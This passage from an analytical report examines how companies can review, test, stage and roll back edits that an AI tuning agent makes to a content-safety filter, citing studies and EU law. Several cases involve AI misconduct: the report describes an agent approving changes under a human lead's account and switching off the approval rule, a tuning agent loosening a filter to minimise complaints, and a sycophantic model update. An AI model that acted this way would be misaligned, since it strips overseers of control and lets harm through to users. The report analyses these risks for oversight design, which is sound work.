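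Setting rules in advance may not spare people these decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who judged every action separately let through about 40% of these overreaching actions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action, such as spending money, and let through about 60%. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and most of the overreaching actions that went ahead were ones people approved when asked. A company that wants to settle its value judgements once, in an acceptance test, could likewise postpone the hard ones and then approve them with little scrutiny.

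### When proposals outnumber reviewers

The best data on volume come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

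People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that counting undone changes misses defects nobody has noticed. This limitation would matter more for a safety filter, because faulty code often breaks something visible, while harmful content that the filter misses usually draws no complaint.

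Suppose a tuning agent proposes 40 edits a day and an expert needs 20 minutes to review each one properly. Reviewing them all would take 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, but the team has only four hours, enough for 12 edits. If the other 28 wait, the backlog reaches 140 edits after a five-day week and would take nearly 47 hours to clear. Some of those edits would have caught harmful content that the filter misses. Others become outdated because the policy changes after the agent tests them.

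To avoid a queue, the team could spend six minutes on each edit, which is long enough to read the new wording but probably not to study the decisions it changes. Or it could review 12 edits properly and approve the other 28 unread, which is close to what happened at the software company. Either way, the approval log would look the same as if an expert had spent 20 minutes on each approved edit.

Using AI to review code does not clearly help developers keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no link between using it and having less difficulty.

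Public code projects give a more mixed picture. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. But teams can apparently return to reviewing, since the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes.

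Reviewers also refuse agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests handled by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Of those without such an approval, 12% of the agents' were merged anyway, compared with 61% of the people's. These reviewers didn't approve agents' work automatically, but an approval rate can't show whether they refused the right changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written changes and found no visible request for changes or correction by a reviewer in 79% of them. This may be because the code was good or because nobody read it closely.

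### When the AI's answer comes first

A tuning agent will normally attach a recommendation to its edit, such as "this exception removes 2,500 false positives and is safe to release". In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI verdict like this affects people checking facts in AI-written sentences. They focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was least confident about, and showed different groups of people different parts of its output.

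People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did much better than unaided people when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. People who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected did better than unaided people when the AI's unseen verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong. Once people had more practice, the quotations stopped helping, and showing them verdicts with reasons and confidence scores lowered their accuracy.

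Human reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. People caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that required applying the written definitions. Most bad filter edits are of the harder type, since the reviewer has to judge how a rule applies. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but a bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no real difference. Everyone saw an AI suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without one.

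*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that developers who started from a code review written by ChatGPT found no more of the planted problems than developers who started without one. ChatGPT had missed more than half of them. Current models would probably find more, but a reviewer who starts with a list of problems may still look mainly at those.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine did too, and found much weaker effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A policy specialist who knows the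 filter well should therefore do better than a paid reviewer who doesn't. But the engineers studied by He and colleagues were experts doing their own jobs, and their reviews still became less thorough as the volume grew.

### Getting round the approval step

On 14 May 2025 someone at xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that its chatbot Grok receives with every conversation. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then produced answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

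xAI had a review process, but someone could deploy a change without going through it. The company reversed the edit, began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot an edit, but a technical block is needed to stop an unapproved edit from going live.

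An AI agent can bypass human review without breaking the approval rule. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London start-up where every change to the main code needed approval from an account other than its author's. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes not made by automated accounts met this requirement, but for 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account.

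Manji, the technical lead, had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which. Before October, agents had also switched off the approval rule for individual changes. This is one small company's account of itself, but the same arrangement could easily arise elsewhere. A tuning agent that works through a policy expert's login can write an edit under its own name and approve it under the expert's. The approver needs credentials that the agent cannot use, and the agent must not be able to change the approval rule.

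### When good numbers outweigh a reviewer's doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI asked people for their judgement before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which reached all users on 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update was still released.

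OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". On 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

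Some of the experts had noticed a problem, but the decision rule gave their doubts too little weight, so more attentive reviewers would not have helped much. A policy expert's doubts about a broad exception could likewise get too little weight if the tuning agent's chart shows half as many false positives. User ratings also resemble complaints about over-blocking, since both reflect what users want at that moment.

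OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and the system prompt. In its fuller account, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to the release process, proposed an optional trial phase for volunteers, and committed to blocking a release over behavioural concerns even when the measurements look good. It made that commitment within a week of starting the withdrawal, so the account can't show whether testers' doubts have since stopped a release.

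Neither company attributed its bad change to an AI agent. Approval can fail in these ways whoever writes the edit, so requiring a human author would not have fixed either process.

### Designing an approval step

An approval is informative only if the reviewer would have refused a bad edit. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a reviewer's judgment depends on what the reviewer sees. Each of their 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one case, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent made the file from raw invoices that the user said not to share.

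| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Bad approvals were clearly less common when people had more information. The benefit of the last step, rearranging the facts, is less certain because its estimated effect ranged from a 20-point fall in bad approvals to a 4-point rise. Even with the best screen, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, though they had only 12 decisions to make and knew their job was to judge them.

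For a filter edit, the equivalent screen would show the old and new wording side by side, followed by the decisions that change. It should list newly allowed and newly blocked items separately, because a list of only the corrected false positives would show just the edit's benefits. If 2,000 decisions change, the reviewer could see every newly allowed item in the most serious categories and a random sample of the rest. The wording alone is not enough, as the advertising study by Wu and colleagues showed.

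The reviewer also needs the evidence against the edit, such as the most harmful content it would let through. Actual examples may work better than arguments. Jain and colleagues showed people two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, which neither helped nor misled them. In content moderation, though, *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports that counterarguments improved the notes people write about misleading posts.

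Reviewers should record a decision before they see the agent's recommendation, and perhaps before they learn who or what wrote the edit. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 125 students and professionals choose between two security fixes, then told them that a person had written one and an AI the other. Some switched to the fix they were told was human, although AI had written both. But reviewers have good reasons to ask about authorship. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) valued clear ownership of AI-written code, and many of those in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) want a named person who can explain a change before they review it. A company can address both concerns by naming the responsible person from the start and revealing who or what drafted the edit after the first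 decision.

That responsible person should not also approve the change, because people who request a change want it to work and may read the results generously. Yet *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the account that submitted an agent-written change also merged it in 77.5% of cases, compared with 57.6% for human-written changes.

Finally, rejecting a filter edit must not create extra work for the reviewer, such as having to write a better one. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some people had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer wrong figures as a result. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

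| Condition | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the exact change | Hossain and colleagues | Fewer unsafe approvals |
| Sees which decisions change | Hossain and colleagues, using consequences of actions | Probably fewer unsafe approvals, but uncertain |
| Sees evidence against the edit | Jain and colleagues, using opposing arguments | No clear effect |
| Decides before seeing the recommendation | Earlier experiments that Jain and colleagues cite | Can reduce over-reliance |
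| Did not request the change | None of these experiments | Unknown |
| Can refuse without extra work | Beck and colleagues | More errors corrected, but also more needless corrections |
| Can refuse without harm to their career | None of these experiments | Unknown |

None of these tests involved edits to a content filter. A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally adding a deliberately bad edit, much as Anthropic did with the dangerous command, and making sure it can never go live. One each workday would give about 20 a month, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches nearly all of them from one who catches half.

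### Fewer reviews, better chosen

Supporters of unattended tuning can argue from this evidence that human approval is mostly for show. Defenders of approval can reply that the evidence supports fewer and better-chosen reviews, not abolishing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that checking every action is already under strain, and mentions Microsoft's proposal to send people only the uncertain or higher-impact actions.

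In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people were less accurate than the AI overall but improved the results where the AI was least confident. The AI alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority view of the human checkers. Using people only for the sentences on which the AI was least confident raised accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%. This worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. A tuning agent that misreads a dialect may be confident in its mistaken edits, and a company that used the agent's confidence to decide which edits need human review would never send those edits to a person.

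The example of the team with four hours shows how much the choice matters. Suppose four of the 40 edits are bad, a 20-minute review catches 80% of bad edits, and a six-minute review catches 40%. These rates are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| How the team uses its time | Bad edits released per day | Edits left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 40 unread | 4.0 | 0 |
| Spends six minutes on each | 2.4 | 0 |
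| Reviews 12 at random and releases the other 28 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Reviews 12 chosen by risk, including three of the four bad edits, and releases the other 28 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Reviews 12 at random and holds the other 28 | 0.2 | 28 |

Carefully reviewing fewer edits is worse than skimming them all if the team picks at random. Under these assumptions, careful review does better only if the selected edits include more than two of the four bad ones. Good candidates for careful review are edits that loosen a rule about a grave harm, change a label or affect many decisions. The team should also review a few of the others at random, partly to find out what its selection misses.

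The table counts all bad edits equally, though one bad edit to a weapons rule could do far more damage than several to a spam rule. The company could let the agent release low-risk edits that pass their tests and hold every high-risk edit for human review. It could also limit the agent to 12 proposals a day and make it choose the most valuable ones. Some users would then wait longer for a wrongful block to end, but the expert would have 20 minutes for each edit.

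## Catching and reversing a bad change after release

A company that can't review every edit in advance could release edits first, watch what happens and restore the old filter if something is wrong. Restoring it is easy with a service like Amazon's Bedrock, which runs AI models and keeps numbered versions of each customer's filter. As the blog Barking Iguana explains, a deployed version stays the same while the customer edits a separate draft. To undo a bad change, the customer sets the application to use an earlier version. But someone has to notice the bad change first. Users may complain within hours about an edit that blocks too much, whereas an edit that lets more harm through can stay in place for months.

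### Why complaints make a filter more permissive

On a social network, the target of an insult can report it, but a chatbot's dangerous answer usually reaches only the person who asked for it. Some harms that the filter misses still come to light, such as an unwanted sexual reply or a fake nude picture that reaches the woman it shows, though instructions for making a poison seldom do.

In the 10-million-output example, the tuning agent's edit halved the false positives but doubled the misses among the day's 1,000 harmful outputs. Suppose the agent can make more edits with the same effect, and its goal is to receive as few complaints and reports as possible. Suppose also, using invented rates, that 1% of wrongly blocked people complain and somebody reports 2% of the missed harms.

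| Edits made | False positives per day | Missed harms per day | Complaints in ten days | Reports of harm in ten days | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 | 10 | 510 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 100 | 250 | 20 | 270 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 200 | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| 3 | 625 | 400 | 63 | 80 | 143 |
| 4 | 313 | 800 | 31 | 160 | 191 |

The agent would stop after the third edit, when the filter misses 40% of harmful outputs, because a fourth would bring in more messages than it prevented. If people reported only one missed harm in a thousand, the agent would make the fourth edit too, and the filter would miss 80%. The drift ends at a point that depends on how many people write in, regardless of how bad the harm is.

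Users irritated by a safeguard can also loosen it without complaining. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users let its coding agent, Codex, run every command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so such a command can do almost anything.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the AI reviewer that decides Codex's permission requests, warns that broad permissions often erase the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard. If too many ordinary actions need review, it advises adding narrow permissions for them "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever". Users can also approve a single denied action for one retry without changing the policy. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the reviewer can still refuse. This reviewer judges actions rather than content, but a content filter could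 have a similar appeal, which would help the person who complained without loosening the rule for everyone else.

Complaints are still worth collecting because they reveal problems that users feel directly. Anthropic once lowered the default effort setting in Claude Code after internal tests showed only slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent. That change didn't involve a safety filter, but it shows that users can object strongly to a loss that looked small in testing. Customers usually don't complain when a filter starts missing more harm, so the company has to look for the misses itself.

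### The cost of measuring misses

In the example, the agent's first edit raised the filter's miss rate from 5% to 10% of harmful outputs. A standard formula gives the number of harmful examples, n, that each version must judge before a tester can reliably tell two miss rates p₁ and p₂ apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 5% and 10%, the result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 harmful examples for each version.

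Only one output in 10,000 is harmful, so a random sample would need about 4.3 million outputs to contain 430 harmful ones. The company produces that many in less than half a day, but labelling them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. Labelling the other version's outputs would take as long again.

Checking only the outputs that the filter allowed is also a slow way to detect a bad change. A team that read 10,000 of these outputs a day would expect to find one missed harm every 20 days before the edit and one every 10 days after it. It could take months to be sure that the rate had changed.

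### Cheaper ways to find misses

Testers can write or collect harmful examples instead of waiting for them to appear in real traffic. A curated attack set of 430 examples takes a few hours to label, and it can include rare harms that a random sample would almost never contain. However, a filter's miss rate on the set doesn't measure its miss rate on real traffic. If half the examples concern weapons but most harmful requests from real users concern fraud, a filter can improve on the set while getting worse in use. The set also leaves out tricks that nobody on the team has thought of.

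In targeted sampling, a second classifier picks out suspicious outputs from real traffic, including those that the filter allowed, and people label a sample of them. If the classifier selected 50,000 of the day's 10 million outputs and these included 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones, about one in 60 would be harmful. Finding 430 harmful examples would then take about 27,000 labels instead of 4.3 million. The classifier would miss the other 200 harmful outputs, which may well be the ones that are hardest for the filter to catch too. The team should therefore also label some outputs that didn't look suspicious and weight them to account for how rarely it samples them. If it labels one in 1,000 of these, each harmful one it finds represents about 1,000, so the estimate will vary widely from sample to sample.

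Running both versions on the same items does the most to reduce the number of examples needed. With a curated set, only the items on which the versions disagree count, as in the significance test that So and colleagues used. If the new version misses everything the old one missed plus another 5%, about 160 examples give an 80% chance of finding at least six items that only the new version missed. Six is enough to meet the 5% limit used in the formula above. Testing an edit that catches some new harms while missing others would require a larger set.

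On live traffic, people need to label only the outputs on which the two versions disagree. In the example, assuming the edit only loosened the filter, the new version allows 2,550 outputs a day that the old one blocked, of which 2,500 are harmless and 50 are harmful. A random sample of 300 of these would take two and a half hours to label and would contain about six harmful ones, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. Finding six would give only a rough estimate of the newly missed harms, anywhere from about 20 to 110 a day, but it would be enough to show that the edit lets through harmful outputs that the old version blocked.

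| Method | Outputs to label | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic | 4.3 million per version | Nothing in principle |
| Curated attack set | 430 per version, or about 160 that both versions judge | Harms that nobody thought to include |
| Targeted sample | About 27,000 per version | Harms that the second classifier doesn't find suspicious |
| Outputs on which the versions disagree | About 300 | Harms that both versions miss |

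The last method measures only the effect of the edit. It does not count the 50 harmful outputs that both versions miss, so a long series of edits could pass while the filter still missed a whole category of harm. Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. Ten edits that each let through five more harmful outputs a day may all look acceptable, although together they double the number of missed harms. The team should therefore also compare the current filter with a fixed older version.

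### When a test finds no misses

Testers often report that a filter caught every harmful example, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, where n is the number of examples. This is called the rule of three. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the filter catches all n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n.

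A filter that catches all 300 harmful examples in a test may therefore still miss 1% of such content, and one that catches all 60 may miss 5%. To show that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000, a team would need to test it on 3,000 examples with no misses. The rule also applies to changed decisions. If people found nothing harmful in a sample of 300 from the day's 2,550, up to 1% of the total, or about 25 outputs a day, could still be harmful.

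The 3/n rule assumes that the examples are a random sample of what the filter will face. Park and colleagues reported that their filter made no errors on 217 hidden prompts, so the rule would put its error rate below about 1.4% (3/217), but the rate on their larger test was 3.2%. The rule can't correct for a sample that is too easy. Real attackers choose their wording to get past the filter, so a company should treat 3/n as optimistic for any harmful content that people work hard to obtain.

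### Trials that affect no users

Before releasing an edit, a company can first run the old and new versions on stored traffic and list the decisions that differ. Codex keeps transcripts of its permission reviewer's past reviews by default, and OpenAI similarly suggests that users ask Codex to analyse them before changing the reviewer's policy. A person should read some of the transcripts too, since otherwise one Codex agent is interpreting the record of another.

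The traffic should be more recent than the examples the tuning agent worked from, so that the new version is tested on examples the agent hasn't seen. Stored traffic also has gaps. If the old filter blocked a request before the model answered it, there is no answer for the new version to check. The team would have to generate the missing answers in a closed test to find out what a looser filter would let through. Some customers don't let a company keep their conversations, and their traffic may differ from everybody else's.

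The next step is silent running, in which the new version runs on live traffic alongside the old one but its decisions have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's two-stage filter this way for a month. Silent running shows how the new version handles current topics and whether it is fast enough at busy times. It requires a second run of the filter on each output, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large model that reasons about each case.

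Neither trial can show how people will react to the change, because nobody can exploit a looser rule before it takes effect. Once it does, someone may discover that calling a request "a scene for my novel" now works and tell thousands of others, so the 50 extra misses a day could become 500. It therefore makes sense to swap the two versions after release and keep the old one running silently. The team can then keep sampling the outputs that only the old version would have blocked, and a sudden rise in their number would be an early warning.

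### Staged release

In the example, if a staged release began with 1% of traffic, the bad edit would let through one extra harmful output every two days. That is three or four in a week, compared with 350 if the company had released the edit to everyone.

Limiting the release to a small share reduces the damage, but it also slows the collection of evidence. That share contains about ten harmful outputs a day, so even if the team could identify every one, it would need 43 days to collect 430. False positives would fall from about 50 a day to 25, a difference that is clear almost at once. A team that widens the release "if results hold" will therefore usually have clear evidence that false positives fell but very little evidence about misses.

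The company also has to choose the 1% carefully. If software assigned each request to a version at random, someone who sent the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance of reaching the looser version at least once. Assigning each account to one version prevents this, although a determined attacker can open many accounts. For filters that guard against grave harms, the company could limit the early stages to customers whose identity it has checked.

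The best-known example of what happens without stages is from 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a new file of detection rules to Windows computers around the world. One rule needed 21 pieces of data, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files had passed the file because of a bug. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many needed repair by hand because they could no longer start up and download the fix.

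CrowdStrike had let customers delay new versions of its program, but it sent rule files to everyone at once. It has since started releasing those files in stages too. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would have known within minutes. A company that runs a safety filter could easily make the same distinction, releasing code carefully and policy text quickly, even though a sentence in the policy can change as many decisions as a new program.

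A crash is also about the easiest failure to detect. If the faulty file had instead made CrowdStrike's software miss one kind of attack, the machines would have kept working, and running it on 1% of them for a week might not have exposed the problem.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop restores the old version or halts the system when a measurement crosses a limit. Codex, for example, interrupts the agent's current turn after the reviewer denies three permission requests in a row, or ten of the last 50 in that turn. This is meant to stop the agent from trying one forbidden route after another.

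The limit counts denials, which software can do without knowing whether they were right. There is no similar limit for a reviewer that approves too much, because a wrong approval looks the same as a right one until someone examines it. A content filter has the same problem. If an automatic stop depends on the number of blocks or complaints, it will react quickly to an edit that makes the filter block too much, but an edit that makes it block too little will look like an improvement.

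To stop the second kind of edit, the company has to send known harmful examples through the live filter and count how many get past. Out of 300 examples that the old version had caught, a filter with the bad edit described above would miss about 16, provided the examples resembled real traffic. The examples must differ from those in the acceptance test, because the edit has already passed that test and rerunning it would mostly detect technical faults. The new examples should include attacks that people have found since the agent wrote the edit.

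Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the company checks every hour, it will get about one a day, and staff will soon learn to ignore them. A stricter limit avoids this but takes longer to detect a small loss.

The stop's action should depend on the edit. Automatic rollback is reasonable when the edit loosened the filter, because restoring the old version brings back some false positives, which are annoying but rarely dangerous. If the edit tightened the filter against a new attack, automatic rollback is risky because it lets the attack work again. A person should then decide whether to keep the over-blocking until somebody has written a narrower rule. In both cases, the tuning agent shouldn't be able to change the limit or switch off the stop.

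### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring the old policy text doesn't always restore the old behaviour. If the company has since changed the model that reads the policy, the same text may produce different decisions, as Zentropi warns its customers. Barking Iguana describes a remedy in Bedrock, where each version of a saved prompt records its model as well as its wording. A filter needs the same kind of record for its threshold and any surrounding code.

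The agent may also have changed the labelled test set. If it relabelled harmful messages as harmless and then deleted the rule that blocked them, restoring the rule alone won't help, because the agent will find the same false positives in its next run and delete the rule again. The same problem arises if the agent added or removed training data.

Frequent edits make a clean rollback even harder. An agent that makes 40 edits a day will have made 480 more by the time someone finds a 12-day-old mistake. Restoring the version before the mistake discards all of them, including any that closed real gaps. Removing only the bad edit creates a policy that nobody has tested, and some later edits may depend on the one removed. A company that wants to rely on rollback therefore has reason to limit how many edits the agent can release before someone checks for missed harms, even if each edit looks good.

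### Harms that rollback cannot undo

A rollback prevents further misses, and for spam that is most of what matters. It does much less for someone whose fake nude picture has already spread, or whose home address a model has given to a stalker. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after three days, it couldn't undo the impulsive decisions that the model had encouraged. Instructions for a weapon are the extreme case, because a single copy may be enough for someone to carry out an attack.

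Wrongly blocking a request can also do lasting harm. Someone who is refused an answer about which medicines are dangerous to combine may need it that evening. Such cases are a reason to fix over-blocking quickly, though most people whose harmless requests are blocked can try again or look elsewhere.

After a rollback, a company can reduce some of the remaining damage by running the restored filter over everything the bad version allowed and having people check what it now blocks. In the example, after a week at full release, they would have about 17,850 outputs to check, 350 of them harmful. The company could then close accounts, warn victims or contact the police. This works only if the company has kept the outputs, and it finds only what the restored filter can recognise.

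Monitoring an edit can take more human work than having an expert review it. Labelling 300 changed decisions takes two and a half hours, while an expert in the earlier example of the overloaded review team needed 20 minutes per edit. At 40 edits a day, labelling would take 100 hours a day. A company could test a week's edits together, but then it couldn't tell which edit had caused a bad result, and users would wait longer for each correction.

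The company can accept smaller samples for insults and spam and fix the occasional mistake afterwards. For grave harms, it needs the full check, which takes as long after release as during silent running, when the new version can't yet let anything through.

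## What law and standards require of records, reviewers and auditors

Testing, approving and reversing an edit to a safety filter all produce evidence, and the company decides how much of it to keep unless a rule requires more. None of the laws discussed below mentions AI agents that edit safety filters. Several apply to the company that runs the filter, but they mostly cover its published error rates, complaint handling and yearly audit. A company could comply with all of them and still be unable to show who approved a particular edit.

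### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to the subject. Legislators wrote it for services that carry other people's content, such as web hosts, social networks and search engines, and it puts the heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to that group on 31 August 2026 as a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot (*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The Commission has applied the general duties of a search engine to ChatGPT since 2024.

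It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users, and that ordinary chat does not necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. That assessment would then also cover the filters that screen chat answers.

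In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the act defines content moderation as acting against illegal or rule-breaking information "provided by recipients of the service", which in practice means users. A prompt typed into a chatbot fits that definition, but it is less clear that an answer written by the company's own model does. Read literally, the duties on moderation therefore apply more clearly to a filter on inputs than to one on outputs, even if the same agent tunes both.

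OpenAI already reports on more than search. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the chat interface, the catalogue of custom chatbots known as GPTs, the developer forum and the Sora 1 video generator, but doesn't make clear whether the figures count blocked answers as well as blocked prompts.

### Error rates in a half-yearly report

Article 15 of the act requires providers, except small firms, to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. For automated tools, the report must give their purposes, indicators of their accuracy, their possible error rate and any safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) prescribes a spreadsheet for this information, with separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Designated services report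 every six months, and all providers must keep their reports public for at least five years.

The recall figure is useful because a company can't calculate it without looking for harmful content that its filter missed. Anthropic published no such figure when it loosened its biology filter. Designated services must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, which could expose a filter that works well in English but badly in Polish. This breakdown would not expose the gaps that Sabadin and colleagues found in Arabic and romanised Hindi, since neither is an official EU language.

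A half-yearly average hides individual edits, however. Suppose a filter normally catches 95% of harmful content, and a bad edit lowers that to 90% for 12 days before somebody reverses it. If the amount of harmful content is steady, recall for the six months would be 94.7%, and few readers would suspect a problem. An agent making 40 edits a day would make more than 7,000 in that time, and the report would give one set of figures for all of them. The template has no field for the number of edits or for who made them.

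The instructions also let the provider choose the test set and require it only to explain and justify each indicator. A provider could therefore report a score on the same labelled examples its agent used to tune the filter.

OpenAI's cover letter describes the company's automated tools in two sentences, which mention human oversight and safeguards against wrong or disproportionate outcomes. The details are left to separate spreadsheets. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds that the company uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, and that staff "may" review flagged content. Neither document explains how the rules behind those tools change.

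Users may not hear about a change either. Under Article 14, a provider must describe its moderation tools in its terms and conditions and tell users about significant changes to those terms. The written policy that a filter applies is normally internal, so an agent could rewrite much of it without triggering a notice, provided the published terms stayed the same. If the agent tightened the filter until it blocked content that the terms allow, the provider might breach its duty to apply its restrictions diligently and proportionately.

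### People for complaints, but not for rules

Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about decisions such as a removal or a suspension. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and may not rely on automated tools alone. However, Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal scholarship, argues that the wording seems to let staff supervise at a high level without examining every complaint.

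The article also applies only to services that store users' information and disseminate it to the public. A forum or a catalogue of chatbots fits that description much better than a private conversation does. Designation as a search engine doesn't change this.

Suppose OpenAI's software removes a custom chatbot that teaches people to recognise bank fraud, and its maker complains. If Article 20 applies, qualified staff must supervise the decision on whether to restore it. A tuning agent could then read the complaint and rewrite the fraud rule for every chatbot in the catalogue. Article 20 would not require anyone to supervise that change, even though it affects all users, because rewriting a rule is not a decision on a complaint.

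Article 17 has a similar limit. A hosting service that removes a user's content must give its reasons, including which of its terms the content broke and whether it used automation to find the content or decide to remove it. The service doesn't have to say how old the rule was or whether an agent wrote it.

Article 34 of the act, which covers risk, bears more directly on the agent. It requires a designated service to assess its risks every year, and also before it deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them. The service must consider how its moderation systems affect those risks and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. This duty covers the design of the service and its algorithms, so it applies whether a user or a model wrote the content. The act doesn't define "critical impact", and the company makes the first judgement. One new exception to a spam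 rule would hardly count, but letting an agent release its own edits to the rules on self-harm probably would.

### What an auditor may see

Article 37 requires an independent audit of each designated service at least once a year, at the company's expense. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company, before the audit starts, to describe its internal controls and hand over "all present and historical measurements" and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance. The company must also explain who makes decisions and how the relevant algorithms interact. Auditors can use the company's test environments and question its staff.

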